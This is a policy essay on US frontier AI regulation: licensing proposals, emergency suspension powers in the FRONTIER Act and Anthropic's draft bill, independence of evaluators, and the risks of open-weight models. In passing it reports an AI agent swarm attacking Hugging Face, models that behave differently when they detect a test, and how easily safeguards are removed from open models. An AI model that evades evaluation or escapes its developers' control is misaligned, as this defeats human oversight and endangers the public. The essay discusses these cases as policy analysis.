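How much power mandatory testing gives the government depends partly on what happens when a test is late. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework under which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body, would have to evaluate each frontier model before release. CAISI could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The institute concludes that the requirement would have force only if CAISI had enough staff and tools to keep up with every release. If a late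 test delayed the release instead, the evaluation would work much like a licence, and a shortage of staff would hold up developers rather than weaken the requirement.

### Licensing since 2023

Licensing was the first strong proposal to get wide attention in Congress. On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability and withdraw the licence from companies that broke its safety standards. He also asked senators not to burden smaller companies and open-source projects. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises AI companies, also supported a new agency, but Christina Montgomery of IBM opposed one and wanted rules for particular uses of AI.

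The subcommittee's leaders, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, published a framework that September. An independent body would have licensed developers of advanced general-purpose models such as GPT-4 and of models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. Licence holders would have had to test their models, manage the risks and report incidents. The framework offered something to both catastrophic-risk and present-harm groups, but Congress never made it law. In 2024 the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, drafted a full bill that would have set up a new agency and sorted AI systems into four tiers of concern. *RTFB*, by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, goes through the bill clause by clause.

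Two objections did the most damage to these proposals. One is that licences protect large companies from competition. In June 2023 Andreessen argued that AI executives who asked for regulation wanted a government-approved cartel. Many present-harm groups, which otherwise have little in common with him, were also suspicious of a rule that OpenAI had requested. The objection is strong against a licence for facial recognition, which small companies also develop. It is weaker against a licence for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, since a company that can pay for such a model can usually pay for the paperwork. A long wait would still hurt a challenger without revenue more than an established company, and the established companies would probably help write the tests.

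The other objection is that regulators lack the skill. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, partly agrees in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He writes that regulators often don't have the information to weigh complicated trade-offs, and that a law from 2023 or 2024 might have created pointless paperwork while missing the real risks. He also notes that a new drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through approval. Even a one-year wait would effectively ban many AI models, because they would be obsolete before release. Supporters of licensing can reply that an agency learns by doing the work, and that CAISI will not acquire the skill while testing remains optional.

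Altman later changed his position, telling another Senate committee in May 2025 that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for the American lead in AI. Hawley and Blumenthal also moved to a milder proposal. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of September 2025 would require developers to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before deployment, but not to pass the tests. Developers who refused to take part would be fined at least $1 million a day.

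Anthropic moved the other way. It asked for punishment after the fact in 2024 and for publication duties in 2025. In the June essay, Amodei argued that the risks had become clear enough for binding rules like those of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aircraft. He wanted mandatory tests by a qualified third party for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could worsen the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release, subject to protections against political favouritism. The FAA certifies an airliner's design before it may carry passengers, so an exact copy of its system would require a licence for every frontier model. Amodei's proposal does not go that far, because it lets the government object to a release but leaves open what happens if the government has not yet decided.

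In the same month, instead of waiting for a new law, the US government used export controls, the rules on supplying sensitive technology to foreigners, against Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had just launched. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, treats the episode as proof that officials can already take a model down and argue about it afterwards. He thinks they did it badly, and that the first use of this power permanently harmed relations with allies and the reputation of American technology. Export law also gives companies little protection, because Congress exempted most decisions under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 from the usual court review of agency decisions.

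The Fable 5 case can be used to support either side. A company that has been through it has good reason to fear officials with broad discretion. Advocates of a formal emergency power can answer that, without a statute that sets deadlines and requires hearings, the government would improvise orders that lack both protections.

### Emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act is the most detailed federal proposal for giving the government power over a model's release. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Rep. Trahan's office defines this as a present or impending risk of a catastrophe, with a threshold almost identical to the one in SB 53.

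Suppose the IVO that assesses a very large developer concludes that a new model could help a beginner to release a pathogen. The procedure would run as follows:

1. The IVO refers the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours.
2. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent. The order expires after 45 days.
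3. If the danger remains, the Secretary makes a written finding and issues a final order, which expires after 90 days. Each renewal needs a fresh finding.
4. The developer can ask for a fast administrative hearing, at which the Secretary has to justify the order. It can then challenge the order in the federal district court in Washington and appeal from there.
5. The Secretary must lift the order once the developer has met its stated conditions or the risk has passed.

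If a final order immediately follows a provisional one, the model could be unavailable for 135 days without a renewal. Defying an order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day, ten times the maximum for breaking the bill's reporting rules, and doing so deliberately would be a crime. The Secretary would also have to send each order to Congress.

Even a 45-day provisional order would be a significant setback for a company. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, about as long as a provisional order. Amodei called that delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

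The hypothetical giant in the previous section earned $30 billion over three years, or about $27 million a day. If all that revenue came from the suspended model, a 45-day suspension would cost it about $1.2 billion, slightly more than the $1 billion in damage at which the bill's definition of catastrophe begins. Counting only money, an order to prevent a $1 billion loss would not be worthwhile even if the loss were certain. But Amodei worries about a swarm of AI agents that could do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An order to prevent a $200 billion loss would be worthwhile if the loss were more than about 0.6% likely. These figures leave out deaths, which would favour the order, and harm to customers who depend on the model, which would count against it. On this rough calculation, the power seems to make sense mainly for dangers far above the bill's $1 billion threshold.

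A harder problem is that a Secretary who waited until a catastrophe was plainly "imminent" might act too late. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, notes that the agents' attack on Hugging Face hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but he feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm with greater abilities could take over much of the internet. Commerce could hardly have called the July attack a catastrophe. To suspend the model, it would have had to find that a far worse attack was imminent, and a developer could have disputed that a danger six months away met that standard. Under the bill's separate rules on incident reports, Commerce would at least have learned of such an attack if it met the definition of a loss of control.

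Section 8 would also be the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. That would protect companies against a repeat of the Fable 5 episode, as long as the government cited that risk. Officials who cited another national-security concern, such as a foreign government's access to the model, could argue that the limit did not apply.

### Anthropic's draft bill

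On 16 October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to a few congressional offices. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) reported the bill's threshold for blocking a model, which was much the same as the FRONTIER Act's. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that the danger had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

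The two texts differ on who acts first. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have had to ask a federal court to stop the model. Hashim (2026) describes the procedure in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. Commerce would have had to make its own detailed case, separate from any independent evaluator's findings. The judge would have decided every question without deferring to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have had to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public.

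Nathan Calvin of Encode objected that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available. He also pointed out that it would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, and that this "likely makes it harder than under existing law" to get a suspension order. He wrote that the bill made him "viscerally angry". Many people in the catastrophic-risk camp had regarded Anthropic as their closest ally among the companies, so the dispute strained the alliance more than another company's opposition would have.

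Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, criticized the draft's rules for evaluators, who would register with Commerce and certify themselves. They would need no licence and have no official standards to meet. He predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, objected that the draft would have given Commerce no power to set standards later, either for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. She argued that a federal law that overrides state safety laws should at least be able to adapt.

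Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, answered the critics in a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces. He said that members of Congress had asked what the company's proposals would look like as a bill, and that the draft did not contain everything Anthropic wanted. He argued that the power to block a model is substantial and needs a guard against abuse, so a court should apply a meaningful standard. He also conceded that it would be a mistake to set the bar so high that nobody ever used the power. The thresholds came from California law, and he thought it was probably time to revisit them. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that the company would revise the draft.

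Cimino compared the procedure to how courts handle urgent dangers at work. Under section 13 of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, the Labor Department must ask a federal judge to close a dangerous workplace. The judge can issue a temporary order without hearing the employer first, but only for five days. Mowshowitz replied that such rules are for ordinary dangers, where a judge can sensibly weigh harms against benefits, while some mistakes with frontier AI may be irreversible. He wants officials to stop the model first and a court to review the decision quickly. He also doubts that Commerce could make its case, because the government's only source inside the company would probably be the evaluator that the developer picked.

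Amodei's own comparison in June supports Mowshowitz on this point, because the FAA can ground an aircraft immediately and hear objections later. It did so with the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, after two crashes had killed 346 people. But most other major aviation regulators had already acted by then, so officials may be slow to use even a strong legal power.

Hashim thinks the draft came from a company protecting itself after "a capricious executive branch" had targeted it. That seems plausible, but the company's motive doesn't make its concern wrong. An official who dislikes a company could misuse an emergency order, and a 45-day suspension would harm the company before any court ruled. A judge who owes the government no deference is a real protection against this. The draft's weakness was that it gave the same protection to a model that might help start a pandemic the following week. Hashim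 also credits the draft with better rules than FRONTIER's on security, containment failures and automated AI research.

Cimino stressed that the draft would leave the government's national-security powers and export controls untouched, a detail that received little attention. The draft would therefore have required officials to follow a demanding court procedure while leaving them the tool they had used against Fable 5. FRONTIER's exclusivity clause might have protected Anthropic better.

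On 30 November Amodei set out five principles for legislation, which *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists as risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and pacing of the whole frontier. Under the second, testing and auditing, the government could use "a well-defined administrative process" to block a commercial release, and even internal training, if the risk to the public were unacceptable (quoted in Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

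| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's October draft | Amodei's November principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a model | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal judge, if Commerce asks | The government, through an administrative process |
| Degree of danger | Imminent risk of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Much the same | "Unacceptable risk to the public" |
| Who evaluates | IVOs that the government licenses | Evaluators that register and certify themselves | Government agencies, or organisations that they license |
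| What an order can cover | Development, deployment and internal use | Release or use | Release, internal training and internal deployment |

The November principles are at least as strong as the FRONTIER Act, or close to it, on all four points, but they are still an outline. Amodei does not specify how long an order lasts, who has to prove what, or whether the model stays available during a dispute. Those were the questions on which the October draft failed to satisfy its critics.

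Others object to Anthropic's prominence in the debate, whatever it proposes. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a reply to Amodei's September essay, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial competition makes the risks worse but pointed out that Amodei's company was winning it. He asked whether the industry should regulate itself at all. Amodei also wrote in November that nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution, since a single careless company could endanger the public. People who agree that government should decide can still disagree about how much the companies should influence the rules.

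### The Senate draft

Three senators had been negotiating another bill since the summer: Republican majority leader John Thune, Republican Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarises what Senate aides and others had told Reuters by mid-September. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophe. The government could also block a model it judged unsafe. To challenge that decision, the company would have to sue in federal court, whereas Anthropic's draft required the Commerce Department to start the lawsuit.

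The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have, and they disagreed about who would run the tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models. Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, identified OpenAI as the most supportive company, although its chief executive had called pre-release approval disastrous sixteen months earlier. OpenAI's two positions can be consistent, since a power to block some models is milder than requiring approval for every model.

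Cruz had cancelled a committee session on AI before the August recess and spoke of holding one in September. By 9 October, Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, judged that a deal on the bill was a long way off. Democrats feared that Republicans would push through their own bill before the new Congress met, and several had begun to offer alternatives. Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs described a bill with a standard-setting agency and an "emergency switch" for shutting down models. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, proposed "constant oversight" of frontier models by the government and independent experts. Trahan published a separate bill based on liability.

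By then, an emergency power had support in both parties. Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said he favoured a kill switch for models that "go rogue". The November elections then gave Democrats control of both chambers from January 2027, which puts Cantwell in line to replace Cruz as chair of the Senate Commerce Committee. *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 25 November 2026) describes how leading Democrats demanded new restrictions after Axios reported on fears inside the AI companies. The Associated Press was still reporting on the party's plans on 4 December, in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). The Thune–Klobuchar draft has little time left in the current Congress, and a Democratic bill would face a president who has dismissed calls for regulation. Steven Cohen of Columbia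 University told Stanton that supporters of such a bill would need enough votes to override a veto.

### Who runs the tests and who pays for them

How well an emergency power works depends on the information its holder receives. If evaluators rely on the companies they examine, they may miss a danger or describe it too mildly for anyone to act.

Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic's draft let developers pay their own evaluators, provided that the payment did not depend on the results. That condition prevents a developer from paying extra for a good report, but an evaluator who honestly gives a bad one may still lose next year's contract. The FRONTIER Act only partly addresses this problem, because each very large developer would hire its own IVO. The government would license IVOs and could oversee their work, the law would forbid material misrepresentations, and the Comptroller General, who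 heads Congress's audit office, would report every year on whether the IVOs were independent of the industry.

Anthropic's June framework contained a better remedy than its October draft. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook*, the framework called for evaluators with no financial ties to the developer, and a system for rating and assigning them so that companies could not choose the most lenient one. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which summarizes the framework, also called for qualified evaluators. The developer would still have hired an evaluator, but the system would have limited its choice.

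There is some evidence that it matters who chooses the auditor. In 2013 Esther Duflo and three other economists published a two-year experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the usual system, industrial plants chose and paid their auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit, and the plants then reduced their pollution.

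The experiment changed several things at once, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the method of payment. Frontier AI also has no standard as simple as a legal limit on smoke, and two honest evaluators might disagree about whether a model is dangerous. But that uncertainty probably makes it easier for an evaluator to be lenient, which strengthens the case against letting developers choose their evaluators. The government could charge all frontier developers a fee and use it to pay assigned evaluators, which would cost the companies roughly the same as hiring their own.

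Klobuchar would involve government experts in the tests. They would not depend on a company for their next contract, and they could use classified information about weapons. But as the Institute for Security and Technology pointed out, an understaffed agency either delays releases or lets them pass unexamined. Amodei's November principles allow both government testers and licensed private ones. A mixture seems reasonable, with private evaluators doing most of the work and officials repeating a sample of it, much as the researchers in Gujarat did.

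Proposals also differ on how often to test. FRONTIER requires a compliance audit each year, with continuing assessment only for the very large developers. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's June framework asked for a risk report at least every six months. A proposal in Massachusetts would require an evaluation every four months. A company may train, use and replace several models between yearly audits. An audit every four months is much more likely to examine a model still in use, but it triples the work, which matters if few people can do it.

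Amodei's preferred solution is to embed evaluators in AI companies. In September he committed Anthropic to giving an outside team, such as the research group METR, roughly the access an employee has, and he compared the team to supervisors who work inside large banks. The evaluators could examine training as well as finished models. Anthropic has since begun working with such evaluators, and Amodei wants the law to require other frontier companies to do the same. Embedded evaluators would give a regulator much better information than a year-end report. They might also come to share the company's views, and that risk grows if the company can choose or dismiss them.

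### Those who want a prohibition

Some supporters would rather stop the most advanced AI than test it. Hinton, Bengio and Bannon all signed the Future of Life Institute's 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks. PauseAI, a campaign group founded in the Netherlands in 2023, wants an international treaty to halt frontier training. In Congress, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, have proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Hashim and Irwin call this position radical but see it gaining support.

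Amodei rejects a halt. He argues in the November essay that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology has great benefits and that it can be built safely, though Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones, but that in 2026 an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He therefore wants "pacing", meaning a waiting period before a much more capable model may help to build its successor, and legal limits on how fast the whole industry advances.

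Both positions are conditional, and much of the disagreement is over who bears the burden of proof. Under the Statement, nobody may build superintelligence until its advocates have convinced scientists and the public. On Amodei's view, companies may continue carefully unless somebody shows that they can't do it safely. Evidence could bring the two closer, for example if researchers found a reliable way to check whether a model was deceiving them. Evidence would help less in deciding who has the right to take the risk, since a campaigner may think that no company should make that decision for everyone else, even if it has estimated the risk correctly.

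People who want a ban can have good reasons to support a weaker law. To enforce a ban, a government would need to know who was training large models, have inspectors who understood them, and have the legal power to stop a training run. FRONTIER would create a register of large developers, a supply of licensed evaluators, and an emergency power that covers development as well as release. Some signatories of the Statement have acted on this or similar reasoning. In 2024 Hinton and Bengio publicly supported SB 1047, which prohibited far less than they later asked for.

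Campaigners who fear loss of control also have reasons to refuse. The government could order a 45-day emergency suspension only if someone noticed an imminent danger, and the campaigners expect that a sufficiently capable model could hide it. A law that approves releases after testing may also persuade the public that the problem is under control, when the campaigners believe nobody knows how to control it. Finally, Congress may not return to the subject for years. Hashim, who is part of the safety movement, warns that a bill as weak as Anthropic's could prevent stronger regulation later.

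These objections apply less to a weak bill that is easy to strengthen later. A campaigner for a ban loses little by supporting a reporting duty that lawmakers can tighten the following year. Anthropic's October draft was much harder to support, because it denied Commerce the power to write stricter standards and barred the states from suspending models on catastrophic-risk grounds, so only another act of Congress could have strengthened it.

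## Whether to restrict models with open weights

An order to suspend a model is useful only if someone can switch the model off. Anthropic runs its Claude models on its own servers, so it could obey the export-control order against Fable 5 in June 2026. The order concerned only foreign users, but Anthropic could not check each user's nationality and disabled the model worldwide, as Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. The next day, according to Lawfare, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with open weights, which anyone can download and run on their own hardware. No government order could have disabled that model worldwide.

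Some supporters of AI regulation want to limit the publication of the most capable models. Others, including people who want strict rules for AI companies, think open weights protect the public from those companies.

### What a developer gives up

The developer of a closed model keeps its weights private and sells access. A developer that publishes the weights can no longer withdraw the model, see what people use it for or stop them from modifying it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) stresses that these losses are permanent. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* also lists benefits for users, who can keep their data private, adapt the model to their own tasks and rely on a version that no company can change or discontinue.

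Most of the usual legal duties assume that the developer keeps some control, so publication affects them differently.

| Duty | Can the developer of an open model meet it? |
|---|---|
| Test the model before release | Yes, but a useful test must cover what the model can do after someone removes its safeguards |
| Publish a safety framework or report | Yes |
| Protect the weights from theft | Only until publication |
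| Report serious incidents | Only those it hears about |
| Monitor use and ban offenders | Only on a service it runs itself |
| Fix a fault after release | Partly: it can publish a better version but can't make anyone switch |
| Shut the model down | Only its own copies |
| Control modified versions | No |

Lawmakers can make developers pay for harm caused by modified versions of their models, even though developers can't prevent the modifications. But if developers were liable for everything anyone did with any copy, few careful companies would publish weights, and the rule would work much like a ban. Holding only the person who modified the model responsible would be too weak, because a criminal gang would ignore the rule. A reasonable middle course is to make developers test, before release, how dangerous their models become without safeguards. California's SB 1047 went further by requiring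 developers to be able to shut down their models and derivatives of them, which was one reason open-source developers opposed the bill. CSIS finds no shutdown requirement in the newer state bills.

### Suspending a model that people have already downloaded

Suppose a laboratory publishes a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations on a Monday, and 50,000 people download it. On Friday the Commerce Department learns that the model can help a beginner make a pathogen. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order that takes effect as soon as the laboratory receives it.

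Unless it said otherwise, the suspension order would cover fine-tuned, compressed and merged versions of the model, as well as later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' text, the order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows of the order and acts in concert with them. The developer would have to remove its download page, close its own service and stop work on any version the order covered. The order would not bind a student or a criminal who downloaded the files and worked alone.

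It is less clear whether the order would bind a platform such as Hugging Face that kept offering copies. The platform might count as acting in concert with the laboratory, or it might argue that it acted independently. The order could even do harm by closing the laboratory's own service, where staff can watch for misuse, while leaving private copies running.

MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, thinks limits on open models can still work. He points out that most people get these models from a few platforms or run them on rented servers, and that the companies providing both are subject to American law. A ban would push a dangerous model underground, where ordinary businesses would not use it. This argument is good for widespread misuse, such as fraud, but weaker for biological weapons, because one determined group with one copy could be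 enough to cause an attack.

The most important time to act on open models is therefore before release, but the July text does little at that stage. A developer may publish its safety report on the same day as the model. Only very large developers need continuing assessment by an IVO. Meta would easily qualify, but a start-up that gives its model away might not have enough revenue to need even a yearly audit. The bill does treat publishing an existing model's weights as a possible "substantial modification", which would require a new report if the change called for a fresh assessment of catastrophic risk.

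### Why some strong supporters of regulation defend open weights

On 31 October 2023, the day before the British government's AI Safety Summit, the non-profit Mozilla published a joint statement on AI safety and openness. The signatories included Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and the journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa. They accepted that people can abuse open models, but said that the same was true of closed ones and that public scrutiny makes technology safer. They called the idea that only tight proprietary control can protect society "naive at best, dangerous at worst". They did not oppose regulation, but feared that hasty rules of the wrong kind would concentrate power in a few companies.

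For groups focused on present harms, perhaps the strongest argument for open weights is that they make independent research easier. If a recruitment firm builds its software on an open model, an outside researcher can test the same model for bias against women without asking the developer's permission, and the developer can't change it halfway through the study. AISI itself uses open weights for some of its safety research.

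The arguments about competition and power returned in July 2026, when reports spread that the Trump administration might restrict Chinese open models. Nvidia organised an open letter, which Microsoft published as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). More than 200 organisations signed, among them Mozilla, Hugging Face, Meta and a16z. They argued that open models let customers avoid dependence on one supplier, and that relying on a few closed models creates a few points of failure. They also conceded that developers can't control weights once they are published and that modified versions are hard to trace. Many signatories have a commercial interest in open models. Nvidia, for example, sells the chips on which people run them. But Mozilla took a similar position in 2023, which suggests that commercial interest is not the whole explanation.

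In a 2023 paper that became a *Nature* article the following year, David Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argued that "open" AI often leaves the large technology companies in control. Whittaker, the president of Signal, and West, who helps run the AI Now Institute, both want to curb those companies. A company may publish a model's weights but keep the training data secret. Few others can afford the computation to train a comparable model, and much of the software that developers rely on came from Meta and Google. A company that publishes a model also gains free improvements from outsiders and can cite its openness when it asks for lighter regulation.

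Open weights still give users some real independence. A hospital that has downloaded a model can keep using it whatever the developer does, but it relies on a rich company for the next model. American officials now make a similar complaint about China. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's committee on China concluded in a joint report that Beijing backs open-weight releases as a strategy to increase global dependence.

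### Marginal risk

In 2024 Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and a large group of co-authors proposed a way to judge these claims in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They argued that the right measure is marginal risk, the danger that an open model adds to what people can already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. Their method has six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model and how.
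2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily defenders could adapt.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" (2024) reviewed earlier research on misuse, including phishing, disinformation and biological weapons, and found the studies too incomplete to establish how much risk open models add. A study might show that a model could explain how to obtain a pathogen, for example, without checking whether a search engine could do the same. The paper expressed more concern about fake intimate images, where open image models had made abuse easier and victims had few defences. Child-safety campaigners and women's groups therefore have reasons unrelated to catastrophe to restrict some open models.

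The main reply is that marginal risk grows with capability. A finding that models added little risk in 2024 doesn't apply to models that can find unknown software flaws. Comparing each new model only with the last can also hide the total increase in risk. Suppose a novice has a 1% chance of making a weapon with existing tools, and each new open model raises it by half a percentage point. Each release adds little, but after ten releases the chance is 6%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the same warning in general terms.

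How much risk an open release adds depends on what it is compared with. Before publishing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its first open release since 2019, OpenAI tested the model on practical biology questions relevant to weapons. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), it scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and two Chinese open models did about as well. Compared with those open models, gpt-oss-120b added little. But the best models, open and closed, were within five points of OpenAI's estimate of human expert performance, which is hardly reassuring.

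The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information only if people can already find it in similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer could defend itself by citing a textbook, but apparently not by citing a rival's open model. This would stop developers from each justifying a small increase in risk by pointing to earlier models. However, another clause counts only weapons assistance "that is not publicly available", and a developer could argue that a rival's open model had already made the assistance available.

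*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) uses marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond that of existing tools, as a guide to how strictly to examine the release, but does not treat it as conclusive. Most evaluations still make no systematic comparison with existing tools, and some models now behave differently when they detect a test. The framework recommends further evaluations when circumstances change, and the strictest checks for any open model that surpasses the best closed ones.

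### How far open models trail closed ones

Researchers usually measure the gap between open and closed models by finding an earlier closed model with the same score as a new open one and counting the months between their releases. AISI found that GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, matched closed models from four months earlier on 70 short hacking tasks. In simulated attacks on whole computer networks, it matched a model nearly seven months older, though AISI considers this weaker evidence because it ran fewer tests. Open models from the first nine months of 2025 had trailed by six to ten months.

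AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts the gap in general ability at a similar four to eight months. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites older research that puts it at six to twelve months.

Open models can be only a few months behind closed ones and still be much less capable. Two closed models made unusually big advances in hacking in April 2026, and AISI warned that its results could not be used to predict whether open models would repeat them. AISI and its American counterpart then tested Kimi K3, a newer Chinese open model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but was well behind the leading American models on offensive cyber tasks.

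The lower cost of open models narrows the practical difference between them and closed models, because an attacker who can afford dozens of attempts may not need the best model. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's older closed models, $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model was less capable.

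### Whether safeguards survive

The results on safeguards are worse. AISI reported that the safeguards of recent open models barely impeded its testing, and that anyone with the weights can often easily undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Kimi K3 helped with exploit development and offensive operations without refusing. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes a separate evaluation that found GLM-5.2 only months behind the leading closed models on capability but far behind on safety. These results come mostly from Chinese models, whose developers may have put less effort into safeguards, so the results don't prove that open models can't have better ones.

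A 2025 experiment by researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit AI laboratory, and AISI was more encouraging. They left texts on dangerous biology out of a model's training data, so the model never learned much of it. This gap withstood much more retraining than ordinary safeguards do, and the model's other abilities did not noticeably suffer. But the model could still use dangerous information that a user supplied. The approach also suits biology better than hacking, because it is hard to keep knowledge of software flaws out of a model that must write good software.

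MacCarthy does not think weak safeguards justify exempting open models from testing. He argues that people can also strip safeguards from closed models, through fine-tuning or distillation. That is true, but a company that sees a customer doing this can close the account, whereas the developer of an open model will probably never know.

### What the law says

The EU AI Act gives open models a limited exemption. During the negotiations over the Act, EleutherAI and other open-source groups asked for proportionate duties that recognised how open developers work. Under Article 53(2), developers that release a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence need not prepare technical documentation for regulators or for businesses that build on the model. They must still have a copyright policy and summarise their training data. The exemption does not cover models that pose systemic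 risk, as the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) confirms. A model as large as Llama 3.1 405B would therefore not normally qualify.

To count legally as "open" here, a model must have a licence that lets people use, modify and redistribute it, so a developer that forbids commercial use doesn't qualify. This partly answers Widder, Whittaker and West, since a company can't get the exemption just by calling its product open. But the Commission's power to ask for a recall works no better on open models than an American emergency order, because the developer can't retrieve copies people have downloaded.

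In the United States, President Biden's 2023 executive order asked the Commerce Department to study open weights. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration reported in July 2024 that there was not enough evidence to restrict them. It recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with agreed warning signs, and be ready to impose restrictions if the risks grew. In January 2025 the department introduced export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted published weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* quotes the department's reason for the exemption, that the benefits "currently outweigh the risks". The Trump administration rescinded the rule that May.

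Export law has long exempted technology that its owner makes freely available, so the government could use export controls against Fable 5 partly because Anthropic had kept it closed. MacCarthy reports that the administration's voluntary safety reviews also appear to exclude open models, partly because of lobbying by Nvidia and start-ups. If so, a company could avoid the government's closest scrutiny by giving up control of its model.

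The July text of the FRONTIER Act has no exemption for open weights and no special duties for them. Its security rules cover only "nonpublic" weights, so open developers need not secure weights they have already published, which would be impossible. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) identifies three serious proposals on frontier AI that were before Congress by early December. Representative Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff had introduced the MONITOR Act, and a bipartisan group in the House had published a draft SAFE AI Act. The MONITOR Act would require government approval before any release of an advanced model. That would matter much more for open models than for closed ones, since officials could not correct a mistaken approval once the weights were public. The SAFE draft would let the Commerce Secretary block a release and would hold developers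 liable when their models harm third parties in unintended ways. Developers of open weights could find that liability hard to insure, depending on how courts treated harm by a modified copy.

### Chinese releases and the case for national limits

Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the strongest open models are Chinese, including GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8. This weakens the case for a purely American limit, because users could switch to a Chinese model that American officials have even less power over.

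There is still a case for barring American companies from publishing the weights of their best models, because the rest of the world would then have to wait until a Chinese company published something as good. On AISI's figures, that wait would be roughly four to seven months for hacking ability. Software companies could use the time to fix flaws that the closed models had found. The delay would be much less useful against a new pathogen, because developing and distributing a vaccine takes longer.

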